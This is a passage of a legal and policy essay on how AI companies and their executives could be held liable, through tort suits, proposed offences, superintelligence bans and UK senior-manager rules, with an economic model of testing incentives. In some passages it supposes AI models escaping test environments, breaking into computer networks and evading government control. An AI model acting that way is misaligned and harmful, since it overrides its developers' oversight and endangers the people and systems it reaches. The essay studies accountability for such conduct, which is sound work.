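California has made some of these cases easier to bring by giving plaintiffs ten years to file certain claims based on torture, war crimes and similar abuses. Saldivar (2020) argues that the state's courts could become a forum for human rights cases, though plaintiffs must still establish jurisdiction over the defendant. That should not be difficult with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, which are all headquartered in California, or with executives who live there. A judge might still decide that the law of the country where the abuse took place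 governs the claim.

State tort law can reach an executive who personally and knowingly helped with the wrongdoing, but not one who only held a senior post. These cases are slow. Indonesian villagers sued ExxonMobil in 2001, alleging that soldiers guarding its gas plant had committed torture and murder. The company settled in 2023, shortly before the trial.

### Chiquita and BNP Paribas

US courts sometimes apply foreign law to harm that occurred abroad, and plaintiffs have won two large verdicts against companies that way.

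Chiquita, the banana company, paid about $1.7 million to a Colombian paramilitary group between 1997 and 2004. An appeals court threw out the victims' ATS claims in 2014 because the events had taken place in Colombia, but their claims under Colombian law survived. In June 2024 a federal jury in Florida ordered the company to pay $38.3 million to the families of eight people the group had murdered. Chiquita said it had paid under threat and would appeal.

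The jury in Florida found that Chiquita had knowingly given the paramilitary group substantial assistance that created a foreseeable risk of harm, and had not acted as a reasonable business would. That is easier to prove than knowledge of particular murders. The verdict was against the company alone, but in July 2025 a Colombian criminal court sentenced seven former executives to more than 11 years in prison for financing the paramilitaries, a decision open to appeal.

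The other verdict came in October 2025, when a New York jury found the French bank BNP Paribas liable for giving Sudan's government access to the American financial system while that government was committing atrocities. Fortune (2025) reported that the three plaintiffs, US citizens who had fled Sudan, won between $6.7 million and $7.3 million each, for a total of $20.75 million. The suit relied on Swiss law, which the bank says does not permit such claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *BNP Paribas Urges Judge to Throw Out $21 Million Sudan Verdict* (2025).

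The trial judge, Alvin Hellerstein, refused to set the verdict aside in January 2026, and the bank appealed in February. Bloomberg Law's *BNP Paribas Says It’s Appealing $21 Million Sudan Verdict* (2026) notes that Hellerstein has delayed thousands of further claims during the appeal, so the total at stake may be far more than $21 million. In *Sudan Litigation* (2025, last updated August 2026), BNP Paribas says that the judge misread Swiss law and excluded evidence that its transactions were lawful in Europe. The Swiss and US governments have filed briefs in the appeal, which was still pending in August 2026.

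The *BNP Paribas* case matters more for AI suppliers than the Chiquita case because the bank provided a general service to a government, as a cloud or AI company might, whereas Chiquita paid killers directly. If the verdict survives, suppliers will have to consider the law of every country where they do relevant work, and some of those laws may impose liability without proof of knowledge. But the plaintiffs won against the bank, not its managers, and victims seeking large sums have little reason to sue an individual who has less money than the employer.

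### Suing in Europe

Claimants can generally sue a European company in its home country, even over harm elsewhere. In 2019 and 2021 the UK Supreme Court let Zambian and Nigerian communities proceed with claims against the British parent companies of mining and oil businesses. Those cases were about pollution and the parent companies' own negligence, so they only indirectly support a claim that a supplier helped a government commit torture.

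After losing in the U.S. Supreme Court on jurisdictional grounds in 2013, Esther Kiobel sued Shell in the Netherlands with three other widows. They accused it of involvement in bribing witnesses against their husbands, whom Nigeria's military government had executed. A court in The Hague accepted jurisdiction but dismissed the claims in 2022 for lack of proof. Evidence was difficult to find decades after the events.

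European Union courts usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. A Falun Gong practitioner suing a European supplier might therefore have to rely on Chinese law, unless the court refused to apply it on grounds of public policy. Since 2017, France's largest companies have had to publish and carry out plans to prevent serious human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains, and victims can seek damages if a company's failure to do so harms them. The duty falls on the company, not its directors, and the law would probably not cover a developer based in California with a small Paris office.

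## New offences proposed for AI companies and their officers

When an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it, nobody may be criminally liable under existing law. During 2026, legislators, campaigners and lawyers proposed new offences to close that gap. Some would punish only the company. Under two proposed bans on superintelligence (AI that could outperform or overpower humans), executives could go to prison for 20 years or for life.

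### Failure to prevent harm

One proposal borrows from the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, which has been in force since September 2025. Under section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a large organisation is guilty if an employee or other associate commits fraud intending to benefit it. The usual defence is to prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Prosecutors don't have to show that any director knew about the fraud.

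Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, proposes an offence in which an AI system takes the place of the fraudster. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company developed and deployed the system, and that the system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold. Internal use would count as deployment, so a company could be guilty if a model escaped from a test and caused that level of harm. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

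A trial for this offence would be about why OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, how well it had sealed the test environment and how quickly its staff noticed the escape. The company holds most of that evidence, which is why Slabe would make it prove that it took care. Prosecutors would not have to find an engineer who meant to break into Hugging Face.

Slabe leaves the harm threshold open, and a high threshold could exclude break-ins that do little damage. The words "developed and deployed" would exclude a bank that carelessly installs another company's model, but would cover a developer that publishes a model's weights, even if someone else later removes the safeguards and causes the harm. The developer would then have to argue that publishing the weights was a reasonable misjudgement about precautions, which is an awkward defence.

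Neither Slabe's proposed offence nor section 199 covers officers. This is a little surprising, because the workplace manslaughter offences that Slabe worked on in Australia exposed officers to up to 25 years in prison if negligence caused a death. If Congress passed his proposal, it could add a clause covering officers. The company's failure would then be the predicate offence that a *Park* prosecution of an AI executive currently lacks.

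Slabe argues that a conviction does more than an award of damages, because a court could order the company to withdraw a model or to build a compliance programme under supervision. He points out that US law already punishes some compliance failures, and that TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to having inadequate controls against money laundering. But that offence requires wilfulness, so it is only a partial precedent for an offence that requires no proof of a mental state.

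### Treating the AI as an employee

In 2015 an assembly robot at a car plant entered an area where it was not supposed to be and killed a worker, Wanda Holbrook. Her husband sued five robotics companies. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) explains that he had to identify some earlier negligent act that led to her death, and couldn't simply argue that one of the companies had killed her.

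*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) proposes that a company be liable for harm caused by an "employed algorithm" as if a human employee had caused it. An algorithm is "employed" if the company has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. The law treats employees' conduct as the company's because the company controls the employees and benefits from their work, and Diamantis argues that both reasons apply equally to its algorithms. He warns that the present rules reward companies for automating work, because replacing employees with algorithms removes some of their liability.

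This approach would make existing crimes, such as computer intrusion, easier to apply to companies, without creating a new offence. It also handles published weights better than Slabe's proposal because liability would move to whoever runs the model, since a developer has little control over a copy running on someone else's computers.

The company would still need the mental state that the crime requires, which Diamantis would infer from patterns of harmful conduct. Slabe also objects that a careful laboratory would be as guilty as a reckless one if their agents did the same thing. That is true, but US law already treats companies this way when an employee disobeys instructions, and judges can consider a good compliance programme at sentencing.

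*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes an Australian alternative called "systems intentionality", in which a company's policies and practices can show its state of mind. If a laboratory's written procedure allowed dangerous tests on computers connected to the internet, a court could treat that procedure as evidence of the risk the company had chosen to accept, without waiting for a pattern of break-ins.

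Neither theory makes an officer guilty. A court could attribute an intention to the company without finding that its chief executive shared it.

### Florida's proposal and a Canadian precedent

On 8 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called for a law that would punish companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that the law could cover any business that owns, controls or distributes such a system. It would also cover companies with "practical control" over how the system was built, trained or released, or over its safety settings. A court could fine the company, make it compensate victims and have it monitored. Uthmeier also suggested that a court might suspend a company's business in the state, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations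 with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*.

Uthmeier's office had not drafted a bill or decided what prosecutors would have to prove about a company's knowledge or intent, and that omission matters more than the list of penalties. In CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, Uthmeier spoke of sanctions for companies "when their chatbots break the law". Taken literally, this would make companies strictly liable for whatever a chatbot tells a criminal. If the law instead required the company to intend the crime, it would add little to Florida's existing accomplice law.

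The word "distributes" is also very broad. An app store distributes chatbots, and a shop that puts somebody else's model on its website arguably does too, though neither can change how the model answers a question about guns.

The proposal was aimed at companies. Speaking about his investigation of OpenAI, Uthmeier acknowledged that a company cannot be jailed and said his office was looking into how far executives were involved. "How aware were they of the behaviors of the crimes that took place?" he asked. The investigation now also covers the murders of two University of South Florida students.

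A Canadian federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, came closer to a usable test. It would have made it a crime to release an AI system while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about that, if the harm then occurred. The offence would have covered individuals as well as companies, and individuals could have gone to prison for just under five years. CIPPIC's *When AI Kills* notes that the bill lapsed in January 2025.

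The Canadian offence applies well to executives because it punishes the decision to release a system. A chief executive who approved a launch after reading that the model coached testers through realistic attacks could be guilty without wanting anyone to die. But an executive who approved only an internal test might not have made the system "available for use".

### Two bans on superintelligence

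Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, anyone who tried to violate or get round these prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

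The summary covers any "person or entity", so an executive who ordered a forbidden training run would be an obvious defendant. It does not specify a required mental state or any defences, or explain what would happen to an executive who failed to stop the run. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, justifies the ban partly by quoting the companies' promises to stop development if they could not make it safe. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get.

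Five days later Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a similar bill in the UK Parliament. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill. ControlAI's earlier draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is much more detailed than the American summary, although the version before Parliament may differ from that draft.

The draft defines superintelligence as a system able to damage national security by overpowering or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It would be a crime to develop such a system intentionally or with "reckless disregard" for the risk of doing so. Intentionally automating AI research would also be a crime. For either offence, an individual could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court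 would normally order the model to be destroyed.

The draft defines "reckless disregard" more broadly than recklessness is usually defined. It would include failing to give the risk due consideration when a reasonable person with the same expertise would have done so. An executive who never thought about the risk could therefore be guilty, which makes the standard closer to negligence. The court would also presume a substantial risk if the work had materially improved certain skills, such as breaking into computers or manipulating people.

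The clause on individuals goes further still. Anyone "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence would be treated as having committed it. Suppose a company's engineers intentionally build a forbidden system and its finance director approved the money for the computers. She might be partly responsible, and to escape conviction she would have to show all of the following:

- she had no intention of taking part in activities that might amount to an offence
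- she could not reasonably have known that she was doing so
- she took all reasonable steps to make sure that she was not

Under *Park*, by contrast, prosecutors must disprove powerlessness once there is some evidence of it, and the usual maximum is one year in prison.

Requiring proof of all three parts would produce odd results. A safety chief who recognised the danger, argued against the project and stayed to limit the damage might lose the defence because she could not claim ignorance. The draft would partly address this by protecting whistleblowers who report in good faith, and it would require ministers to create a scheme for companies that report their own accidents.

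The bill would cover a chief executive in California who directed a forbidden project at a London laboratory, because that would count as acting in the UK, but it would not cover work done wholly abroad. It is unlikely to become law. Bills from individual MPs very rarely do, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, and Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that ministers would not support this one but were considering narrower measures.

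| Proposal | Who is liable | For what | Mental state | Defence | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to prevent harm (Slabe) | The company | Serious harm by its AI system | None to prove | Reasonable precautions and due diligence | Not set; could include withdrawing a model |
| AI as employee (Diamantis) | The company | Any existing offence or civil wrong | Inferred from patterns of harm, where the offence requires one | Those in existing law | Those in existing law |
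| Florida | Companies that own, control or distribute the system | An AI system's part in a crime | Undecided | Undecided | Fines, payments to victims, monitoring, perhaps suspension |
| Canada (lapsed) | Companies and individuals | Releasing a system that causes serious harm | Knowledge or recklessness | Lawful excuse | Just under five years for individuals; fines |
| US ban (Sanders and Casar) | Companies and individuals | Developing or deploying superintelligence, or evading the pause | None in the summary | None in the summary | 20 years; "corporate death penalty" |
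| UK ban (ControlAI's draft) | Companies and individuals, including those partly responsible | Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence; automating AI research | Intent, or for development "reckless disregard"; none to prove for those partly responsible | Three-part defence for individuals | Life; 10 per cent of turnover |

### Laws that already name a senior manager

Two British laws take a more modest approach, in which somebody at the company knows in advance that they will be responsible.

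The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, demand information from online services. Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure compliance. If the company commits an offence by failing to comply, and the named manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent it, the manager is also guilty of an offence. In more serious cases, such as those involving false information or destroyed evidence, the manager can be imprisoned for up to two years. Prosecutors must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps, which ControlAI's draft would not require.

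Ofcom can also order a company to take particular steps to protect children. Disobeying such an order without a reasonable excuse can be a crime, and an officer who consented, connived or was neglectful is also guilty. The order sets out what the company must do, so the officer does not have to guess what a general duty of safety requires.

The Senior Managers Regime in banking assigns responsibility much more thoroughly. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold senior bankers responsible for committee decisions. Since 2016, regulators have had to approve each senior manager before they start work. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing who is responsible for what.

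If a bank breaks a rule, its regulators can fine or ban the senior manager in charge of that area for not taking the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. In 2023, one regulator fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer at TSB Bank, £81,620 because he had not made sure that a key supplier was ready for a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. The head of safety testing at an AI laboratory could easily make the same mistake with an outside evaluator.

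These penalties are regulatory rather than criminal. A separate criminal offence applies to a senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail, and it carries up to seven years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the manager knew the decision might cause the bank to fail and that the decision fell far below the expected standard. No prosecutions are known.

### What a responsible officer clause would need

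The state laws on frontier models carry only civil penalties, so a legislature that wanted to reach officers would first have to make some violations crimes. Suppose it required developers, before staff connect a model to the internet, to test whether the model can break into computers. A company skips the test, and the model gets into a hospital's network.

The duty should be specific enough for an officer to check whether the company has met it. An officer can check whether a test took place, whether the company reported an incident, or whether it obeyed a regulator's order to withdraw a model, but would have to guess what a duty to "prevent catastrophic harm" required. A duty to follow the company's own safety framework would also be clear, though the statute would have to set minimum contents for the framework so that a company could not comply with an empty one.

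The company should have to register the officer responsible for each duty, and that officer must have the power to delay a release and the budget to run the tests. Otherwise the company could register a compliance manager who has no influence. If it registered nobody, or somebody without real authority, the chief executive should be responsible.

A good defence would protect officers who took all reasonable steps, even if they knew about the danger. If an officer refused to approve the release and told the board why, but the chief executive overruled the refusal, the chief executive should become the responsible officer and the officer who refused should not be guilty. Congress or a state legislature could follow the Online Safety Act in requiring prosecutors to prove that the officer's steps were inadequate.

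The penalty could rise with fault, as it does under the Clean Water Act. An officer who carelessly let the company skip the test might face a fine and a ban from senior jobs at AI developers. An officer who knew that staff had skipped it and connected the model anyway might face prison. This would avoid the due process problem in *DeCoster*, because nobody would go to prison without personal fault.

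### Objections and replies

A criminal law must give fair notice of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because judges could not tell which crimes it covered. The Sanders and Casar definition is vulnerable to the same challenge. It includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and prosecutors could argue that some current models already do. Vagueness is a strong objection to a general ban, but a weak one to a law that punishes executives for ignoring a specific test requirement or order.

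Criminal penalties could also discourage useful research. Training a model to find security flaws so that hospitals can fix them may also make it better at attacks, and under ControlAI's draft that improvement could trigger the presumption of substantial risk. Slabe rejects strict criminal liability and includes a due-diligence defence because he accepts that convicting careful laboratories would deter work that society wants. He may be too optimistic that a responsible laboratory would have little to worry about, since a jury would judge its precautions after something had gone badly wrong. Approved testing standards would give researchers more certainty.

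Some laws already make the accused prove a defence. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the US Supreme Court let a state require a murder defendant to prove a defence that did not negate any element of the crime. British health and safety law makes employers prove that further precautions were not reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal upheld that rule in 2002, partly because the defendants could not go to prison. Reversing the burden is therefore easier to justify for a company facing a fine than for an executive facing life imprisonment. Parliament originally planned to make senior managers in banking prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the idea in 2016.

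The federal government may also challenge state AI laws in court. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that sought a single national AI policy and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to bring such challenges. *Mind the Gap*, a University of Miami law review article about an earlier Florida AI bill, raises doubts about federal pre-emption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. But an executive order alone cannot override state law, and Congress had not passed a general ban on state AI rules. A state can also usually prosecute people outside its borders whose acts cause harm inside them.

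Both Republicans and Democrats have resisted the president's position. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had opposed an attempt in Congress to block state AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida’s DeSantis Proposes New AI Safeguards on Privacy, Minors* (2025). Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but Illinois, other states forge* (2026) describes Democratic-led Illinois as one of the states that went ahead with regulation anyway.

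### The Illinois liability limit

Illinois also considered the opposite approach. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), filed in February as SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a human did it.

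A developer would keep this protection if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release. The protection would not depend on following the protocol after release, when a company might learn that people were misusing the model.

The bill would have mattered most in civil cases, where victims usually have to prove only negligence and sometimes don't have to prove fault at all. It would have made less difference to serious criminal charges, most of which already require at least recklessness. It was also unclear whether the bill would have protected officers, because it defined a developer as the person or organisation that trained the model.

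OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, as Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low", because companies that do something highly dangerous are often liable even without fault. An OpenAI spokesperson said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses.

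In May OpenAI changed its position. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the state senate in written testimony, "we do not support the liability safe harbor" (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on liability for support.

The bill never got out of committee. The Senate repeatedly extended its deadline, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the rival bill, SB 315, which contains no such shield. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026).

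## What each doctrine would lead executives to do

Personal liability has its greatest effect on executives who never go to trial. To avoid prosecution, they may change what they test, what they write down and which jobs they accept, and some of those changes make nobody safer. Economic theory predicts many of these reactions fairly well, but the evidence on how executives actually respond is incomplete.

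### Why punish people as well as companies

A company that must pay for all the harm it causes already has a reason to make its staff careful. In *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (1993), Polinsky and Shavell argue that this may not be enough, because a company can't punish its employees very severely. It can dismiss them, but they may find other work, and if it sues them, it can recover only what they own.

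In their example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. Its probability is 4 per cent if an employee is careless and 1 per cent if he is careful, and being careful costs him $2,000. Care is worthwhile because it reduces the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000. But after an accident the company can at most withhold his pay of about $32,000. Being careful lowers his chance of losing that pay by three percentage points, which is worth only about $970 to him, so he doesn't take care. If the state can also fine him $100,000, being careful is worth about $4,000 to him, so he does.

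The company also benefits, although it has to pay higher wages to people who risk a fine. Fewer accidents cut its total cost for each employee's annual output from $50,000 to $38,000.

Fines stop working when the harm is much larger than the employee's wealth. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) describe prison as a possible option in that situation, but a second-best one because it costs society more than a fine. Some founders of AI companies are very rich, but a serious accident could still cost more than they own.

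Polinsky and Shavell would make companies strictly liable but punish employees only for negligence. An employee who can avoid all punishment by meeting a standard of care has a strong reason to meet it, so the state rarely has to carry out its threat of prison. Their argument supports Judge Gruender's reading of *Park*, which requires negligence. They also warn that employees who fear a wrong verdict may take excessive precautions or avoid useful work.

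Mullin and Snyder (2009), in *Should Firms be Allowed to Indemnify Their Employees for Sanctions?*, are more sceptical of punishing individuals. They find that punishing the company alone is usually more efficient, because prosecutors sometimes charge innocent people at law-abiding companies. But in their model, a high enough combination of fines on the company and the employee always deters the crime, which is doubtful for an AI disaster that would bankrupt the developer many times over.

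### A model of one release decision

In this example of how much the legal rule can matter, an executive must decide whether to test a new AI system before releasing it. The numbers are invented and measure costs to the executive personally.

- The system has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw.
- If it has the flaw and nobody fixes it, there is a 20 per cent chance that prosecutors will charge the executive and win.
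- The sanction costs the executive 30.
- A test that always finds the flaw costs 0.1, and fixing the flaw costs 1.

If the law punishes only knowing release, an executive's cheapest choice is not to test. Not testing costs 0, because an executive who doesn't test can't be punished. Testing costs 0.1, plus a 10 per cent chance of paying 1 for a fix, for an expected total of 0.2. The executive would fix any flaw the test found, because knowingly releasing it would carry a 20 per cent chance of losing 30, an expected cost of 6.

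If the law punishes executives for failing to prevent the harm, ignorance no longer helps them. Not testing now costs 0.6 (10 per cent of 20 per cent of 30), while testing still costs 0.2.

| Rule | Cost of not testing | Cost of testing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only for knowing release | 0 | 0.2 | Don't test |
| The same, but courts treat not testing as knowledge half the time | 0.3 | 0.2 | Test |
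| Liability for failure to prevent | 0.6 | 0.2 | Test |
| The same, but insurance or the company bears 80 per cent of the sanction | 0.12 | 0.2 | Don't test |

The second row depends on wilful blindness. If *w* is the probability that a court treats the decision not to test as knowledge, the expected loss from not testing is 0.6*w*, and testing has the lower expected loss once *w* exceeds one third. The US test requires the defendant to believe that the fact is highly probable. An executive who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a flaw does not meet that test, so *w* is probably well below one third until somebody warns him.

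Liability for failure to prevent also works only if executives expect it to be enforced. With these numbers, testing is not worthwhile if the chance of prosecution for an unfixed flaw is below about 7 per cent. Prosecutions of officers who knew nothing are rare, and the 2025 executive order discourages them. Executives who expect a pardon have less reason to pay for testing. Williams (2026), in *Trump pardons 11, including defendants convicted of Clean Air Act violations*, reports that in July 2026 the president pardoned nine people convicted in Clean Air Act cases.

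An expensive fix causes a different problem, because it can discourage testing even under the stricter rule. Suppose the only remedy is to retrain the system, which would cost the executive 5.5. An executive who knew about the flaw would retrain the system, because releasing it anyway has an expected cost of 6. But testing would cost 0.65 in total and not testing would cost 0.6, so the executive would rather not test. This is more likely the more serious and deep-seated the flaws are.

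Real tests also miss some flaws. If the test finds only 80 per cent of flaws and the law punishes every failure to prevent harm, testing costs the executive 0.3, which includes liability for the flaws it misses. If the law excuses an executive who tested properly, testing costs only 0.18. Both figures are below the 0.6 cost of not testing, but the excuse makes testing more attractive. This is a simple version of Polinsky and Shavell's argument for negligence.

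The example leaves out other motives executives have for testing, such as customers insisting on it, the risk that victims will sue the company, and not wanting to hurt anyone. The law matters most when those motives are weak or a rival is about to release its own system.

### Knowledge tests and unread reports

Executives who are liable only for what they know have several simple ways to know less. They can ask for a one-word risk rating instead of the test results, have staff brief them orally, or sell a government a copy of the model that sends no data back to the company. The ICC's standard for civilian superiors is especially easy to exploit, since it probably excuses a chief executive who never opens a report.

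A large AI laboratory can't avoid testing altogether, because it has to measure its models to improve and sell them, and California requires it to publish a safety framework. It is more likely to avoid learning about particular risks. It might test carefully whether a model can write software and much less carefully whether it helps people plan attacks.

Directors who don't read what they receive face more risk under civil law than under criminal law. Petrin discusses a 2026 decision in which the Federal Court of Australia said that having too much information to cope with does not excuse directors. The court accepted that AI could help them read board papers, but urged caution about using AI summaries in place of careful reading. If an AI summary left out a danger, an executive who relied on it might honestly not know about the danger and so escape a criminal charge that requires knowledge,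 but a civil claim for careless oversight could still succeed.

Executives could also leave more decisions to AI. If an automated system tests and approves each update, nobody may have known about a flaw when the company released it. Petrin expects AI eventually to push the law towards holding companies responsible as organisations, with managers' personal fault mattering only marginally. That shift would remove the incentive to stay ignorant, but also much of the personal deterrence that Polinsky and Shavell want.

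Under a purpose test, like the strict reading of Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, executives can learn a good deal about a customer's crimes without becoming liable, so they have less reason to avoid the facts. They have more reason to sell everyone the same product and refuse special requests, because a custom feature can be evidence of purpose. The test may stop a company from building a tool for finding dissidents, but it gives executives little reason to stop selling the company's ordinary product to the secret police.

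### Control tests and giving up control

Liability under both *Park* and command responsibility depends on control. An executive can respond to either rule by supervising more closely, for example by requiring senior approval for each release, monitoring how people use the model and making sure staff can shut it down quickly.

A developer could instead give up some control by publishing a model's weights, installing a copy on the customer's own computers, or having a separate company run the risky part of the business. Customers may get a cheaper or more private service, but the developer can no longer correct problems that arise.

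How well publishing a model's weights protects an executive depends on when the law requires the executive to have had control. An officer who approves the release can still stop it at that moment, so giving up control afterwards is a weak answer to a charge about the release itself, but a much better one to a charge about what users did a year later. Lawmakers can close this gap by attaching liability to the release, as Slabe's proposed offence would. Diamantis's proposal would move liability to whoever runs the model, which would give a developer worried about liability another reason to publish the weights.

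### Paper trails and scapegoats

*Park* excuses an officer who was powerless to prevent the violation, so middle managers have a reason to record their lack of power. A safety manager who wants more time for tests would ask for it in writing and keep the refusal. A written request can be useful because it forces the person with the real power to make a decision and take responsibility for it. The practice becomes wasteful when managers send long lists of every imaginable risk, mainly to avoid blame.

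The chief executive can't easily claim to have been powerless. But if prosecutors have to prove negligence, having put a qualified person in charge of safety helps the chief executive's defense. The easiest way to do this is to appoint a head of safety with an impressive title but no power to delay a release. After an accident, that person is the obvious suspect, although they may have had the least influence over the decision to release.

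Prosecutors' policies can encourage companies to blame individuals. Business Law Today (2016) describes a Justice Department policy under which a company got no credit for cooperating unless it gave prosecutors all relevant facts about the individuals involved. The policy was meant to stop companies from buying protection for their executives. But executives often oversee the internal investigations that produce those facts, and they have an incentive to blame lower-level employees. Having independent directors or outside investigators run the investigation would reduce that problem.

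### Who pays the officer's penalty

In the example above, the executive goes back to not testing once someone else bears more than two thirds of the sanction. This is a realistic concern because companies often pay their officers' legal costs and sometimes their fines.

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a company may reimburse an officer who acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was in, or not opposed to, the company's interests. In a criminal case, the officer must also have had "no reasonable cause to believe" the conduct was unlawful, according to the rule quoted in Zuckerman Spaeder's *Aleynikov v Goldman and Indemnification*.

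An officer convicted under *Park* who knew nothing of the violation can often meet that condition, but one who knowingly broke the law usually can't. Reimbursement therefore weakens the liability that encourages testing much more than it weakens liability for knowing misconduct.

California, where several of the leading laboratories are based, goes further. Its labour code requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs, according to Woodruff Sawyer, an insurance broker. A court might not extend this rule to a criminal fine, but the rule makes it harder for companies to leave officers to pay their own lawyers.

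Congress can forbid companies from reimbursing their officers. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials, bars companies from paying their officers' fines under the Act, even indirectly, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2010). It does not mention defence costs. When reimbursement is forbidden, officers rely on directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which typically covers lawyers' fees but excludes fines and, after a final judgment, deliberate crimes. Coverage for lawyers' fees is still valuable because defending a major fraud case can cost tens of millions of dollars, far more than the $100,000 fine each of the DeCosters paid.

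Nobody else can serve an officer's prison sentence or industry ban. If prison and a lost career make up half of the loss of 30 in the example, the expected loss from not testing is at least 0.3 even when insurance covers everything else, and testing is again the better choice. A short ban may therefore deter an executive more than a large fine that somebody else will pay.

Economists don't generally recommend banning reimbursement. Polinsky and Shavell would allow both reimbursement and insurance, as long as the employee and the company together pay for the full harm. The company then has good reason to insist on testing. But they probably wouldn't pay for the full harm in the case of frontier AI, because California's maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation and the harm could be many times larger.

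Mullin and Snyder think a ban on companies reimbursing employees' penalties is justified only in very limited circumstances. One is when prosecutors need an employee's help against the company. A penalty that the company can't reimburse gives prosecutors something to bargain with, because prosecutors can, as Mullin and Snyder note, reduce it in return for cooperation.

### The Uber security chief

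Joseph Sullivan, who hid a data theft from the FTC, became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, when the agency was already investigating a 2014 breach. In that breach, a hacker had found a login key in public code on GitHub, where developers store their work, and used it to download data about tens of thousands of drivers. Sullivan testified to the FTC about Uber's security, including its use of encryption.

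In October 2016 hackers found the same kind of key in Uber's private GitHub account. They downloaded the unencrypted names and driving licence numbers of about 600,000 people. *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), the Ninth Circuit opinion upholding Sullivan's conviction, describes the cover-up. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme that rewards outside researchers for reporting security flaws. In return, the hackers signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as research.

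Sullivan helped draft the agreement and told Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, that the hackers had signed it. He did not tell Uber's general counsel. He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted. When Dara Khosrowshahi took over as chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him that the hackers had not downloaded any data. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired him and disclosed the breach.

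The jury convicted Sullivan of obstruction and misprision, the crime of concealing a felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, according to KTVU's *Former Uber exec sentenced for covering up data breach* (2023), but the judge gave him probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 29 June 2026, according to its *Order List* (2026).

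Nobody faced criminal charges for Uber's poor security, even though hackers had used the same weakness twice. Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023) reports that Sullivan was probably the first security executive to face charges for mishandling a breach. Prosecutors charged him over the cover-up, which was easier to prove because they had the agreement with the hackers and the statements to the FTC. To convict someone over the security itself, they would have had to find a suitable offence and show what a competent company would have done.

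This is only one case, but it fits the pattern in the food industry, where prosecutors also concentrate on people who lied. Executives can reasonably conclude that hiding an incident from investigators puts them at greater legal risk than the incident itself.

The company's treatment also showed the value of disclosure. Uber avoided prosecution partly because its new management promptly investigated and disclosed the breach, according to Insurance Journal (2022). It had already paid $148 million to settle with the states, the Justice Department (2022) noted. Its agreement with prosecutors also required it to "cooperate fully with the Sullivan Prosecution". Sullivan was culpable, but Uber protected itself partly by helping to convict him. Kalanick, who knew about the agreement with the hackers, was never charged.

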